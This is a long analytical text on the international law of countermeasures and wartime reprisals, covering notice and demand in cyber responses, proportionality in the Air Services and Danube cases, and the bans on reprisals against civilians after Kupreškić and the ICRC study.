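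How much the victim loses by waiting depends on what it wants to do. It can disconnect its own machines, block incoming traffic and repair the flaw without breaching any obligation, so it doesn't need to make a demand first. It needs the law of countermeasures when it wants to break into systems in another country. The case for doing so without warning is strong while the attack is still running and can be stopped only at its source. The case is weaker once service is restored and the victim is seeking reparation.

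A covert response is also poorly suited to inducing compliance. If B's computers fail and B never learns who did it or why, B has no reason to release the boats and cannot tell when the response has ended. Cyber operations can be hard to end whether or not they are covert, since malware may spread to systems that nobody meant to hit. An operation that blocks a server for as long as A keeps sending traffic is easier to stop than a program that copies itself and deletes files.

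### What states have said about notice

Governments have stated their views on these questions in published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of the classifications below come from Dias, who distinguished states that would drop the demand in an emergency from states that mention only the notice.

| View on cyber countermeasures | States and year of position |
|---|---|
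| The demand applies strictly, as elsewhere | Czech Republic, 2024 |
| The demand may be unnecessary in exceptional, urgent cases | United States, United Kingdom, Switzerland and Italy, 2021; Costa Rica, 2023 |
| Notice may be unnecessary in urgent cases, with no express exception for the demand | France and the Netherlands, 2019; Israel and Finland, 2020; Norway, 2021; Sweden, 2022; Denmark, 2023; Austria, 2024 |
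| State practice must still define the scope of notice | Canada, 2022 |

Costa Rica published its position about a year after the ransomware attacks. The states in the third row largely follow Article 52, which already excuses notice in urgent cases. Austria adds, in the text CCDCOE reproduces, that the exception may be especially necessary for cyber countermeasures.

Israel's position goes further than the table shows. Roy Schöndorf, then the country's deputy attorney general for international law, said in 2020 that there was "no absolute duty under international law to notify" a state before a cyber countermeasure. His statement appears in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He thought advance notice was more realistic in trade, where the wrongdoer can reconsider but cannot frustrate the response. He also held that a state may choose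 not to disclose who attacked it, for reasons such as national security and foreign relations. A state that never discloses this can never make a demand, because a demand tells the attacker that its victim has identified it.

Dias concludes that the demand is still generally required in cyberspace, although five states would sometimes drop it. Changing this rule, she finds, would take more state practice, accompanied by a belief that the law permits it. She finds custom on notice unsettled, both in cyberspace and outside it. Both conclusions rest on the views of a minority of states. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 states with published positions in October 2026, less than a fifth of the UN's members. Newer positions include those of Colombia and Thailand, both from 2025, and Latvia, whose cabinet approved one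 on 1 December 2026 (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Cabinet of Ministers approves Latvia’s position*, 2026).

Covert operations can do little to settle the matter, because custom develops from conduct that other states can see and accept or protest against. A state that retaliates in secret, without demand or notice, gives them nothing to respond to.

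## Measuring a proportionate response

Once B refuses A's demand, A must decide how much harm its response may do. It could turn away one of the airline's flights each week, or every flight until the ten boats are returned. The Naulilaa test would rule out only grossly excessive responses. The ILC Articles set a stricter test, based largely on an arbitration about air routes and a judgment about the Danube.

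### The wording of Article 51

Under Article 51, countermeasures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and the comparison must also allow for how grave the wrong was and for "the rights in question". The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Article 51. Proportionality* treats the injury as the main measure and the other two factors as reasons to adjust it.

The injury is A's loss from the breach, such as the use of the boats, the spoiled catch and the crews' wages. A can put a figure on most of it. Gravity covers the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest the broken rule protects. If B's government ordered the seizure knowing the boats were inside the treaty line, the breach is graver than if a coastguard captain misread his chart, even if A's losses are the same. The "rights in question" belong to both sides, so a court would consider B's right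 to land its planes as well as A's right to fish. It may also consider the position of other states, such as a landlocked neighbour whose travellers depend on the same flights.

In its 1996 draft, the Commission wrote that countermeasures "shall not be out of proportion" to the gravity of the wrong and its effects on the injured state. It replaced this negative wording with the positive "commensurate" because it feared giving too much latitude to states inclined to abuse countermeasures. Suppose A lost $10 million and the airport closure costs B $20 million. A would probably be safe under the Naulilaa wording, since double the injury is hardly out of all proportion to it. Under Article 51, A has to explain why $20 million is commensurate with $10 million, for example by showing that B broke the treaty deliberately. The Commission conceded that nobody can determine proportion precisely under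 either wording, so the change mainly gives the retaliating state more to justify. In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Article 51, though not itself binding, sets out a recognised principle of customary law.

### The flights to Paris

In 1978 the airline Pan Am planned to resume flights from the American west coast to Paris by way of London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. A 1946 agreement between the United States and France regulated such changes of aircraft in their own territory but did not mention other countries. France took this to mean that the change in London was prohibited, while the United States thought it was allowed. According to the United Nations' *Case Concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), French police wrote reports on the flights of 1 and 2 May. On 3 May they surrounded the plane at Orly airport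 and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board, and Pan Am suspended the service.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May its airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France barred Pan Am's. The order was due to take effect on 12 July, but on 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement under which the United States withdrew it.

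France still asked the arbitrators whether the order had been lawful. It argued that Air France stood to lose far more than Pan Am had lost. It also objected that the United States had responded to the denial of a disputed right by threatening an undisputed one. The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent. The tribunal held that it had to weigh not only the airlines' losses but also "the importance of the questions of principle arising from the alleged breach". The United States had built its air transport policy on agreements with many countries, so a French victory on changes of aircraft could presumably have harmed it on more than one route. In that light, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate" to the arbitrators.

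The Commission later described the American response as rather more severe than the French action in its economic effect on the French carriers. The tribunal still found it proportionate because it also weighed the principle at stake. This reasoning favours states with many treaties. A small country with a single air agreement could not have cited a worldwide policy, although it might have depended on that one route much more than the United States depended on its route to Paris.

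The award is also weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. Neither government had supplied enough figures to test proportionality, and the arbitrators admitted that they had made only "a very approximative appreciation". One of them, Paul Reuter, accepted the legal test but had "serious doubts" that the American measures met it. He thought a tribunal should judge a question of principle by its probable effects. That approach would at least have required the United States to show what a French victory would cost.

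### The diverted Danube

In the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, considerations of principle counted against the injured state, Czechoslovakia. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to jointly build and run a system of locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and then abandoned most of it, while Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its main installations. After years of talks failed, Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory in October 1992 and took 80 to 90 per cent of the water for its own use before returning it to the main riverbed.

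The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had asked it many times to resume work. But the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because it was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of the Danube, a shared river and a border. This deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, on the Hungarian bank. Slovakia, which defended the case after Czechoslovakia broke up, argued that Hungary had agreed to the diversion in 1977. The judges answered that Hungary had agreed only to a joint operation with shared benefits, and that it did not forfeit its basic right to the river by breaking the treaty.

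The Court never estimated what either side had lost. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin, who dissented, thought it should have compared like with like wherever possible, weighing the two sides' financial losses, environmental damage and use of the river separately. By Slovakia's figures, Czechoslovakia had spent $2.3 billion on the project by May 1989, and Hungary had put no sum on its own losses. An empty canal and idle structures would have endangered the environment for a long time. Hungary's withdrawal had also prevented Czechoslovakia from using its share of the water as the two had agreed. Vereshchetin accepted that Czechoslovakia perhaps should have let more water into the old riverbed, but he did not think this made the whole diversion unlawful.

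His method lets a reader check each step, which the majority's does not. But it favours harms that someone has already valued in money. He gave little weight to Hungary's claims about future damage because they were uncertain, and damage to a river landscape is usually uncertain when it begins. The majority avoided this problem by treating Hungary's share of the river as a right that Czechoslovakia's losses could not outweigh. But it did not say how much water Czechoslovakia could lawfully have taken, so a government in the same position would learn only that 80 per cent is too much.

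*Proportionality in International Law* argues that a high degree of accord is emerging on the standards for judging whether countermeasures are proportionate. The two cases support this claim about which factors matter, since both courts looked beyond the amounts of money at stake. There is less agreement on how much weight to give each factor. Reuter and Vereshchetin accepted much the same factors as their colleagues, but Reuter was left in doubt and Vereshchetin reached the opposite result.

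### Responding in kind or in another field

A response is in kind when the injured state suspends the same obligation that the wrongdoer broke, or a closely related one. If B keeps A's boats out of its waters, A responds in kind by keeping B's boats out of its own. The law also allows A to respond in another field, for example by closing its airports to B's planes. The Commission explained in *Countermeasures* why it did not require responses in kind. The injured state may have no matching obligation left to suspend, because it has already performed its side of the bargain or because only the wrongdoer had made a promise. Some wrongs must also not be copied. If B tortures A's fishermen, A may not torture B's, because A owes the duty not to torture to the people themselves as well as to B.

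The Commission nevertheless thought that a response under the same or a closely related obligation was more likely to be proportionate, and gave the Air Services case as its example. Such a response is easier to measure, because an outsider can compare ten excluded boats with ten excluded boats but needs a common measure to compare boats with flights. The arbitrators also remarked that the American order would have restored the balance between the two governments' positions in a negative way, with each side's airline losing a service.

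Suspending the same obligation that the other state breached may not cause the same amount of harm. If B seizes ten of A's boats and A responds by excluding B's boats from its waters, the response is weak if B has two boats fishing there and harsh if it has two hundred. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube concerned the same river and treaty as Hungary's breach, but the International Court of Justice still found it disproportionate.

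Reprisals in war may also be in kind or not, as Kalshoven explains. If B sends out soldiers in A's uniforms, A responds in kind by sending out its own soldiers in B's. If A instead uses expanding bullets against B's troops, the reprisal is not in kind, because it breaks an unrelated rule of the laws of war. An army may have to break an unrelated rule because it is unable to copy the enemy's breach or, as with the abuse of prisoners, is forbidden to.

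Kalshoven's measure of proportionality is stricter than Article 51's. A reprisal may not cause more damage and suffering than the enemy's unlawful conduct did, regardless of the gravity of the violation or the principle at stake. The comparison is still difficult when the reprisal and the violation are of different kinds. No commander can say, for example, how many casualties from expanding bullets equal one ambush by soldiers in the wrong uniform.

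### Three yardsticks

These rules and cases draw on three ideas of how large a response should be. The first is equal harm, where the wrongdoer loses about as much as the victim did. The second is the gravity of the wrong, where a more serious breach allows a larger response even if it did little damage. The third is inducement, where the response may be as large as needed to make the wrongdoer comply.

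The US Department of State's *Draft Articles on State Responsibility* (1997), which comments on the Commission's 1996 draft, traced the inducement test to older legal textbooks. In 1885 the English jurist Robert Phillimore had related the response to the inducement needed to satisfy the original debt, and a standard treatise of 1952 referred to the compulsion necessary to get reparation. The United States thought the draft put too much weight on gravity, which it called vague. It wanted the rule to consider what the injured state was trying to achieve, and argued that customary law sometimes allows a response greater than the wrong. In the Commission's final text, inducement is the purpose of a countermeasure under Article 49 but not a factor in Article 51.

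The measures can give very different results. Suppose the seizures frighten A's whole fleet away for a season. A loses $10 million, and B's boats, alone on the fishing grounds, earn an extra $24 million.

- Equal harm allows A to close its airports until B has lost about $10 million. B is still $14 million better off than if it had kept the treaty.
- Inducement requires a response that costs B more than $24 million, because at any lower price B does better by keeping A's boats out.
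- Gravity produces no figure of its own. A court might accept a response of $15 million or $20 million to a deliberate seizure and less than $10 million to an honest mistake about the chart, but no tribunal has published a scale.

Equal harm is not always the mildest of the three. If the seizures had earned B only $4 million, a response costing B slightly more than that would have been enough to induce it to stop, although A had lost $10 million. Equal harm is also nearly enough once the season is over and A wants only compensation. B must then either pay $10 million or put up with the closed airports, so a closure that costs it a little over $10 million should induce it to pay. Equal harm is far too little to induce the wrongdoer to stop when the wrong is still going on and earns it much more than it costs the victim.

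### When a proportionate response cannot deter

Now suppose B is deciding, before the season, whether to seize the boats. It may doubt that A will respond, because closing the airports would also hurt A's hotels and exporters, or because A might not find out who took the boats. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A responds, and let *R* be what the response would cost B. B expects to lose *p* × *R*. A deters the seizure only if *p* × *R* is greater than 24, so *R* must be greater than 24 divided by *p*.

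| Probability that A responds | Response needed to deter a gain of $24 million | As a multiple of A's injury | Gain that a response of $10 million can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | over $24 million | 2.4 | $10 million |
| 80% | over $30 million | 3 | $8 million |
| 50% | over $48 million | 4.8 | $5 million |
| 25% | over $96 million | 9.6 | $2.5 million |

More generally, let *L* be the victim's loss, *G* the wrongdoer's gain and *k* the largest multiple of the loss that the law allows. A lawful response can deter only if *p* × *k* × *L* is greater than *G*. Under strict equal harm *k* is 1, so even a certain response cannot deter a wrong when the wrongdoer's gain is at least as large as the victim's loss. If a court accepted a response of three times the injury, A could deter B in the example only if B thought a response more than 80 per cent likely. Repeating the seizure and the response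 every season does not change this, because B's gains and losses then grow at the same rate.

This calculation assumes that B cares only about these amounts. A real government might also worry that other states will stop trusting its promises, which would make deterrence easier. Or it might find giving way so humiliating that even $24 million would not persuade it.

### A limit even on necessary measures

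Even if A proved that nothing under $24 million would persuade B, A would not be entitled to impose that amount on the Commission's reading. The Commission wrote that proportionality is "a limitation even on measures which may be justified under article 49". A response must therefore not exceed what is needed or what is commensurate, whichever is lower. A must stop at roughly $4 million if that is what B gains, and may have no lawful countermeasure large enough to work if B gains $24 million.

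Tribunals have not always kept the two limits apart. In a 2009 dispute over American cotton subsidies, WTO arbitrators cited Article 51 when they distinguished the purpose of countermeasures from their permitted level. But in 2007, the tribunal hearing Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle's claim against Mexico over its soft drink tax held that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim without impairing the protection of investors. That reasoning concerns necessity, and it would apply even to a small tax.

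In his dissent, Vereshchetin complained forcefully that the limit leaves injured states without a remedy. He wrote that if Czechoslovakia could not divert the river, the Court should in fairness have indicated some other lawful way to bring Hungary back to the treaty. He could find no effective one. Ending the treaty would have given Hungary the result it wanted, and the majority acknowledged that it would not have brought the project closer to completion. Litigation was slow, with more than four years between the application to the Court and the hearings.

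The complaint is sound for profitable wrongs, because a state that gains enough from a breach can tolerate every proportionate response. But an inducement test would be a poor replacement because it sets no upper limit. The more a wrongdoer profits, or the more stubborn it is, the more its victim could do to it. A government that would rather lose $200 million than back down over ten boats would expose its population to a response of more than $200 million. The State Department saw this danger and added that steps to induce compliance should not escalate the dispute, but it gave no figure at which they would have to stop.

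A higher limit would also help mainly strong states. A small country that cannot impose $10 million of losses on a large one gains nothing from permission to impose $24 million. According to *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), teaching material from IILJ, an international law institute at New York University, many members of the Commission from developing countries feared that powerful states would use countermeasures to pressure weaker ones, which could not realistically respond in the same way. A United Nations record of 2001 summarises a debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in which one speaker described the main difficulty as balancing flexibility and effectiveness against abuse, especially of smaller or weaker states.

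Mistaken accusations are another reason for a low limit. A state that is unsure who wronged it is less likely to respond, so the formula calls for a larger response just when the victim is most likely to respond against the wrong state. Suppose one accusation in five is false. If victims respond with $10 million each time, innocent states lose an average of $2 million per accusation. If victims respond with the $96 million that the formula requires when the probability of a response is 25 per cent, the average loss is $19.2 million.

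A has other ways to raise the cost of the seizure without a larger countermeasure. Retorsion breaks no obligation, so Article 51 does not limit it. If A also cancels voluntary aid worth $15 million to B, the two measures cost B $25 million, which is enough to deter the seizure if B is certain of both. A can also make its response more likely. If a court would accept a $30 million response to a deliberate breach, B expects to lose $15 million if it thinks a response is 50 per cent likely and $27 million if it thinks one is 90 per cent likely. Announcing the response in advance and carrying it out every time therefore provides some of the deterrence that, under the inducement yardstick, would come from a larger countermeasure.

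These measures will still leave some profitable breaches undeterred. That seems acceptable while each state decides for itself who broke the law. The argument for a low limit is weaker when an impartial body has already established the breach, because its finding makes mistakes and false pretexts less likely.

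## The bans on reprisals against civilians and other protected people

Proportionality limits how much harm a response may do, but the law bans reprisals against some people and objects altogether, however small the reprisal. If state B's guards murder ten captured soldiers from state A's army, A may not shoot even one of the prisoners it holds. States have extended these bans to more people and objects since 1929, and under the latest major treaty a reprisal may lawfully target little except enemy forces and military sites. Governments still disagree about whether the last major addition, a ban on reprisals against civilians in enemy territory, binds states that never accepted it.

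### The treaties from 1929 to 1977

The 1929 Geneva Convention banned reprisals against prisoners of war, the people an army can most easily reach. Lindsay Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* traces how later treaties extended the ban. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 added the wounded, medical staff and civilians in enemy hands, and a 1954 convention added cultural property. Additional Protocol I of 1977 then covered civilians and civilian objects wherever they are.

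| Protected from reprisals | Treaty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | Geneva Convention of 1929; Third Geneva Convention, 1949 | 2; 13 |
| Wounded and sick soldiers on land, medical and religious staff, medical buildings and equipment | First Geneva Convention, 1949 | 46 |
| The same groups at sea, and the shipwrecked | Second Geneva Convention, 1949 | 47 |
| Civilians in enemy hands, chiefly in occupied territory | Fourth Geneva Convention, 1949 | 33 |
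| Cultural property | Hague Convention, 1954 | 4 |
| The wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical and religious staff and equipment | Additional Protocol I, 1977 | 20 |
| The civilian population and individual civilians | Additional Protocol I | 51(6) |
| Civilian objects | Additional Protocol I | 52(1) |
| Historic monuments, works of art and places of worship | Additional Protocol I | 53(c) |
| Objects people need to survive, such as crops and drinking water | Additional Protocol I | 54(4) |
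| The natural environment | Additional Protocol I | 55(2) |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | Additional Protocol I | 56(4) |

Suppose state A's army occupies a town in state B. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids A to take reprisals against a baker who lives there, but that ban does not cover the baker's sister, who lives in B's unoccupied capital. Before 1977, A could have argued that bombing her street was a lawful reprisal if it met conditions such as prior warning and proportionality. Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I removes that argument for every state that has joined the Protocol.

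Soldiers in the field can still be targeted in reprisal. Attacking them is already lawful, so a reprisal against them must use a method the law normally forbids, such as attacking in enemy uniform. Stuart Casey-Maslen, in a 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, suggests expanding bullets and blinding lasers as other possible examples. He excludes chemical weapons because the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised "never under any circumstances" to use them. A separate protocol on mines and booby-traps forbids directing these weapons at civilians in reprisal.

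Article 50 of the ILC Articles sets similar limits on countermeasures in peacetime. A state taking countermeasures must still respect the ban on threatening or using force, obligations that protect fundamental human rights, and humanitarian obligations that prohibit reprisals. It must also respect all other peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement, such as the ban on genocide, and the inviolability of the other state's diplomats and embassies. For example, state A may close its airports to state B's airline, but it may not torture B's citizens or jail B's ambassador.

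Article 50 prohibits certain kinds of harm but does not protect every bystander. The airline's cabin crew may still lose their jobs, although they had nothing to do with the ten fishing boats.

### States that kept the option

Moir counts 174 parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not among them. If the ban on reprisals against enemy civilians exists only in the Protocol, these states may still take such reprisals, but if it is also customary law, it binds them too. A customary ban would also bind a state that joined the Protocol with a reservation, because a reservation changes only what the state owes under the treaty.

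At the conference that drafted the Protocol, 77 states voted for Article 51 and 16 abstained. Only France voted against, on the ground that the article was contrary to existing law. The United Kingdom ratified in 1998 with a reservation that would let it take measures that Articles 51 to 55 prohibit, on these conditions:

- The enemy has made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects, in breach of Article 51 or 52.
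- Britain's sole purpose is to make the enemy stop.
- The enemy has ignored a formal warning, and the decision comes from the highest level of government.
- The measures are not disproportionate to the violations and end when the violations end.
- The measures do not breach the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

The reservation is narrower than the old right of reprisal. An enemy's misuse of British uniforms alone would not trigger it. It stops at Article 55, so Britain remains bound not to attack dams or nuclear power stations as a reprisal. But Britain alone would judge whether the enemy's attacks were deliberate, which may be the hardest fact to establish after an air raid.

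France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations. Germany and Italy, for example, said they would answer serious and systematic violations "with all means admissible under international law". Moir points out that this wording is circular, because if international law forbids reprisals against civilians, such reprisals are not admissible means. Egypt later told the International Court of Justice that the bans were absolute and customary. France's 2022 military manual forbids reprisals against civilians outright, but around the same time France told the International Law Commission that a ban on reprisals against the environment was not yet customary law.

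The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. In 1978 the head of its delegation reported that the conference had "gone unreasonably far" in prohibiting reprisals. He doubted that a nation could absorb massive and continuing attacks on its civilians without responding in kind, and complained that the Protocol offered no workable substitute. The Defense Department now argues in its manual that the ban removes a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides, but accepts that even lawful reprisals are unlikely to work. A 1995 US naval handbook expressly allowed reprisals against enemy civilians outside occupied territory, though a note to the 1999 edition called them inappropriate in most circumstances.

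### The Kupreškić judgment

On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia, killed Muslim residents and burned their homes. Prosecutors charged six men over the attack. Their defence suggested that the attack was justified because Muslims were doing the same to Croats. In *Kupreškić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY, 2000) rejected this and also argued that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians everywhere. Its argument has six premises, some much stronger than others.

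The judges began by arguing that one army's crimes cannot release the other from its duties under humanitarian law, because states promised to respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances" and the rules exist to protect human beings. This defeats the defence that the enemy committed the same crimes, which courts had rejected after the Second World War. The argument is weaker against reprisals, because their defenders accept that the duty continues and claim a narrow exception to enforce it. The 1949 Conventions also contain separate articles against reprisals, which the drafters would hardly have needed if "in all circumstances" had already excluded them.

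The judges admitted that the consistent state practice on which custom normally rests was lacking. They relied instead on the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899 that protects people under "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. In their view, the clause allows a humanitarian rule to emerge mainly from states' belief that the law requires it, even when there is little practice. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* concludes that the judges justified a rule as valid rather than identifying an existing customary one. That seems right, since they would not have needed to rely so heavily on the Martens Clause if they could have found the rule in state practice.

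The judges then argued that reprisals against civilians are inherently barbarous. Those responsible for the first crime are usually unknown or out of reach, so the retaliating army kills people whose only connection to them is nationality. The judges thought this incompatible with human rights, and cited the Commission's 1996 draft of Article 50, which excluded countermeasures "derogating from basic human rights". Critics rarely dispute this description, but they do question whether the barbarity of a practice proves that states have agreed to outlaw it.

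A fourth premise was that reprisals had once been almost the only way to enforce the laws of war, but courts could now prosecute war criminals. The judges called prosecution "fairly efficacious". Moir, who supports their conclusion, concedes that recent conflicts may not provide compelling evidence that it is.

As evidence that states considered the ban binding, the judges cited older military manuals, a 1970 General Assembly resolution against reprisals on civilians, the many ratifications of the Protocol, and a 1983 Red Cross memorandum. They added that in fifty years of wars only Iraq had claimed a right to such reprisals in practice, while France and Britain had claimed it only hypothetically. Christopher Greenwood, whose work on reprisals the judges' critics often cite, replied that a state's acceptance of a duty by treaty does not show that it thought it was already bound. He also denied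 that Britain's reservation was hypothetical, since it states plainly what Britain takes the law to be. The Red Cross is not a state, so its memorandum cannot create customary law. The US Army's 1956 manual, one of those the judges cited, forbade reprisals against people protected by the Geneva Conventions and allowed them against enemy troops. The judges inferred that civilians in combat zones were protected too, but the passage they quoted does not mention them.

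The judges' final premise came from common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and sets minimum rules for civil wars. It prohibits violence against people who take no active part in the fighting "at any time and in any place whatsoever". The Commission had read it as excluding reprisals, and the International Court of Justice had held in 1986 that it also states a minimum for wars between states. The judges thought it would be absurd to protect civilians from reprisals in a civil war but not in an international one. Greenwood found this argument attractive but thinly supported by state practice. It is still the strongest part of the judgment, because every state has accepted the text of Article 3 and a critic has to explain why that text does not cover a deliberate killing.

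The judges did not need any of this to decide the case. Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had both ratified the Protocol by 1993, so Article 51(6) applied. Greenwood added that the villagers were under Croat control during the attack, so the Fourth Geneva Convention protected them as well. The British military manual says that the tribunal's claim about custom "flies in the face of most of the state practice that exists". Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the laws of war, called the claim "extravagant". According to the International Crimes Database, the appeal judges reversed the convictions of three defendants in October 2001.

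The tribunal later seemed less certain. When it convicted Milan Martić in 2007 for the rocket attacks on Zagreb, it reasoned that reprisals must respect the protection of civilians "to the extent possible". The Guide to Humanitarian Law, from the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, reads the judgment as confirming the ban. Casey-Maslen thinks it shows the tribunal was willing to consider that some reprisals affecting civilians might be lawful, and the wording supports his reading. If the judges had thought every such reprisal unlawful, they would have had little reason to ask whether Martić had given a formal warning.

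### The Red Cross rules and Moir's reappraisal

The ICRC published its study of customary humanitarian law in 2005, five years after *Kupreškić*. Rule 145 allows reprisals in international wars only under strict conditions, and only where international law does not prohibit them. Rule 146 prohibits reprisals against people whom the Geneva Conventions protect, and Rule 147 does the same for objects protected by the Conventions and the 1954 convention on cultural property. Under Rule 148, the parties to a civil war have no right to belligerent reprisals.

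These rules do not protect the baker's sister in B's capital. In its study of customary law, the ICRC found it difficult to conclude that a ban on reprisals against civilians in combat zones had "yet crystallized", and equally difficult to say that a right to such reprisals still existed based on the practice of a few states. The ICRC's online casebook, however, lists the civilian population among the targets against which reprisals "are always prohibited". That is true for parties to the Protocol, but for other states it goes further than the study does. The study's general rules, listed in Jean-Marie Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, include Rule 1, against attacking civilians, and Rule 103, against collective punishment. They do not settle the question, because a belligerent that claims a reprisal admits that its act would ordinarily break such rules and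 argues that it has an excuse.

Moir accepts much of the criticism of *Kupreškić* but thinks there is more likely than not a customary ban. Moir relies partly on the argument from common Article 3 and partly on the claim that only Britain and the United States have firmly opposed the ban. Germany and Egypt have treated it as customary, and France and Italy have been inconsistent. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when neither country had joined the Protocol, the Security Council condemned both for attacking civilians. Britain's delegate accused them of ignoring their "obligations" to civilians, which Moir says must have been customary.

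Several of these inferences are weaker than they look. Britain's delegate could have meant the ordinary duty not to attack civilians, which binds everyone, and could have thought that neither country had met the conditions for a reprisal. Moir also cites the votes for a 2007 General Assembly resolution that recalled the ban, and notes that only the United States voted against the resolution. But the resolution was about the rights of children, and reprisals came up in its fortieth paragraph, so we can infer little about a government's view of reprisals from its vote.

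Moir also reads recent state comments inconsistently. In 2022 the International Law Commission adopted a principle against reprisals on the natural environment. The commissioners disagreed about whether it was already custom, and they included it partly to promote the law's development. Moir took Germany's welcome of the principle as support for the ban on reprisals against civilians, since the environment is a civilian object. But when Canada and Ireland doubted that the principle was custom, Moir replied that they had spoken only about the environment. Israel also told the Commission that none of the Protocol's articles on reprisals reflected custom, although it seemed to approve of the proposal as a development of the law.

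The evidence therefore supports a trend toward a customary ban better than an established rule. Governments almost never claim a right to take reprisals against civilians, and even some that deny a customary ban exists would welcome one. It is therefore hard to say with confidence that the right survives, which is roughly the ICRC's conclusion.

### Whether the United States can stand outside

Even a settled customary rule might not bind a "persistent objector", a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting. Moir would exempt Britain and the United States from the ban on this ground.

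Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, and Allen Weiner, who teaches law there, argued in *International Security* in 2021 that the United States is not exempt from the ban on reprisals against civilians. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, summarises their argument and his reply in *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* (2021). By his account, they held that the Protocol's ban had become customary law, that the United States could show no record of persistent objection, and that American officials had in effect withdrawn earlier US objections.

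Ford replied that the officials' statements contained no legal views and came before the government had explained its objections, so the statements could not have withdrawn those objections. He added that later documents repeated the traditional doctrine. He first cited the Army's *Law of War Deskbook* and later the *Operational Law Handbook*, which had restated the doctrine in every edition available online since 2001. Sagan and Weiner criticized Ford for at first citing only one document. They argued that the United States had never really objected, and cited presidential guidance from 2013 and 2020 on the use of nuclear weapons, in which it promised not to target civilian populations intentionally.

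Ford has the stronger argument in this last exchange. A promise not to target civilians states the ordinary rule, and reprisal doctrine applies after the enemy has broken it. The handbooks he cites are modest evidence, since military lawyers wrote them to train other lawyers, but the government soon stated its position directly. In comments the United Nations published in January 2022, the United States told the Commission that the Protocol's ban had been an innovation in 1977 and that the proposed ban on environmental reprisals was not customary law. These comments make it hard to argue that the United States had dropped its objection.

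Sagan and Weiner still had a point about what objection requires. Their disagreement with Ford was partly about the burden of proof. Ford wants anyone who asserts a new rule to prove it, and American silence then does not weaken the American position. If the rule already exists, a state that claims an exemption must justify the exemption, and objections scattered through handbooks look weaker.

### Civil wars

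Neither common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, mentions reprisals. In another Lieber Institute post, Veronika Bílková, a Czech international lawyer, describes three views on whether they are allowed in civil wars. Some lawyers think reprisals exist only between states, so a breach committed in a civil war in answer to another is simply a breach. Others think that because the treaties don't mention reprisals, both sides may take them without limit. A third group accepts reprisals in principle but subjects them to the limits in common Article 3 and customary law.

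Bílková concluded in 2014 that reprisals were inapplicable, though the law might be moving towards the third view. Rule 148 also denies the right to take reprisals. If rebels fight in the army's uniforms, the government may not respond with a breach of its own, but it can still prosecute them. The rebels have no comparable option if the government breaks the law first.

Romani thinks reprisals have a use in civil wars because they put an armed group on equal terms with the state it is fighting. Bílková replies that the two sides are already equal in one respect, since neither may take reprisals. She adds that civil wars lack institutions that could supervise reprisals. Romani's proposal would give rebels something they want, but states have for decades resisted giving armed groups legal standing, and they are unlikely to start by granting them a right to break the rules.

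### Why the bans are absolute

Moir gives two main reasons for the bans. Reprisals tend to hurt people who did not commit the original wrong, and they tend to provoke further violations instead of restoring compliance with the law. These tendencies alone do not justify an absolute ban, because it applies even when a reprisal would have worked.

The argument from innocence comes closer to justifying an absolute ban. B's crime gives A a claim against B, but not on the life of the baker's sister, who owes A nothing and cannot order B's army to stop. If A kills the people on her street to send a message to B's generals, it uses her death as a means of pressure, whether or not the message succeeds. Anyone who accepts that an army may never deliberately kill innocent people as a means must therefore accept that the ban is absolute.

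The 1978 American report shows how the argument from innocence can be resisted. A's own civilians are innocent too, and they are being bombed. If killing 100 people in B would save 1,000 in A, someone who counts lives will say that the ban leads to 900 more deaths. The laws of war also tolerate some civilian deaths as a side effect of striking military targets, under the rule of proportionality in attack. Innocence therefore supports an absolute ban only if killing a person deliberately is worse than causing her death as a foreseen side effect or failing to prevent another death. Many people believe this, but it is a moral premise that evidence about wars cannot establish.

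By contrast, the argument from failure depends entirely on how often reprisals fail. Suppose a reprisal kills 100 civilians. It saves 1,000 if it works, but if it fails, the enemy retaliates and kills another 400. If lives on both sides count equally and *q* is the chance that the reprisal works, the expected gain in lives is 1,000*q* − 100 − 400(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above about 36 per cent. A government that put its chances at 50 per cent would expect to save a net 200 lives, but if the true chance were 20 per cent, the reprisal would lead to a net loss of 220 lives on average.

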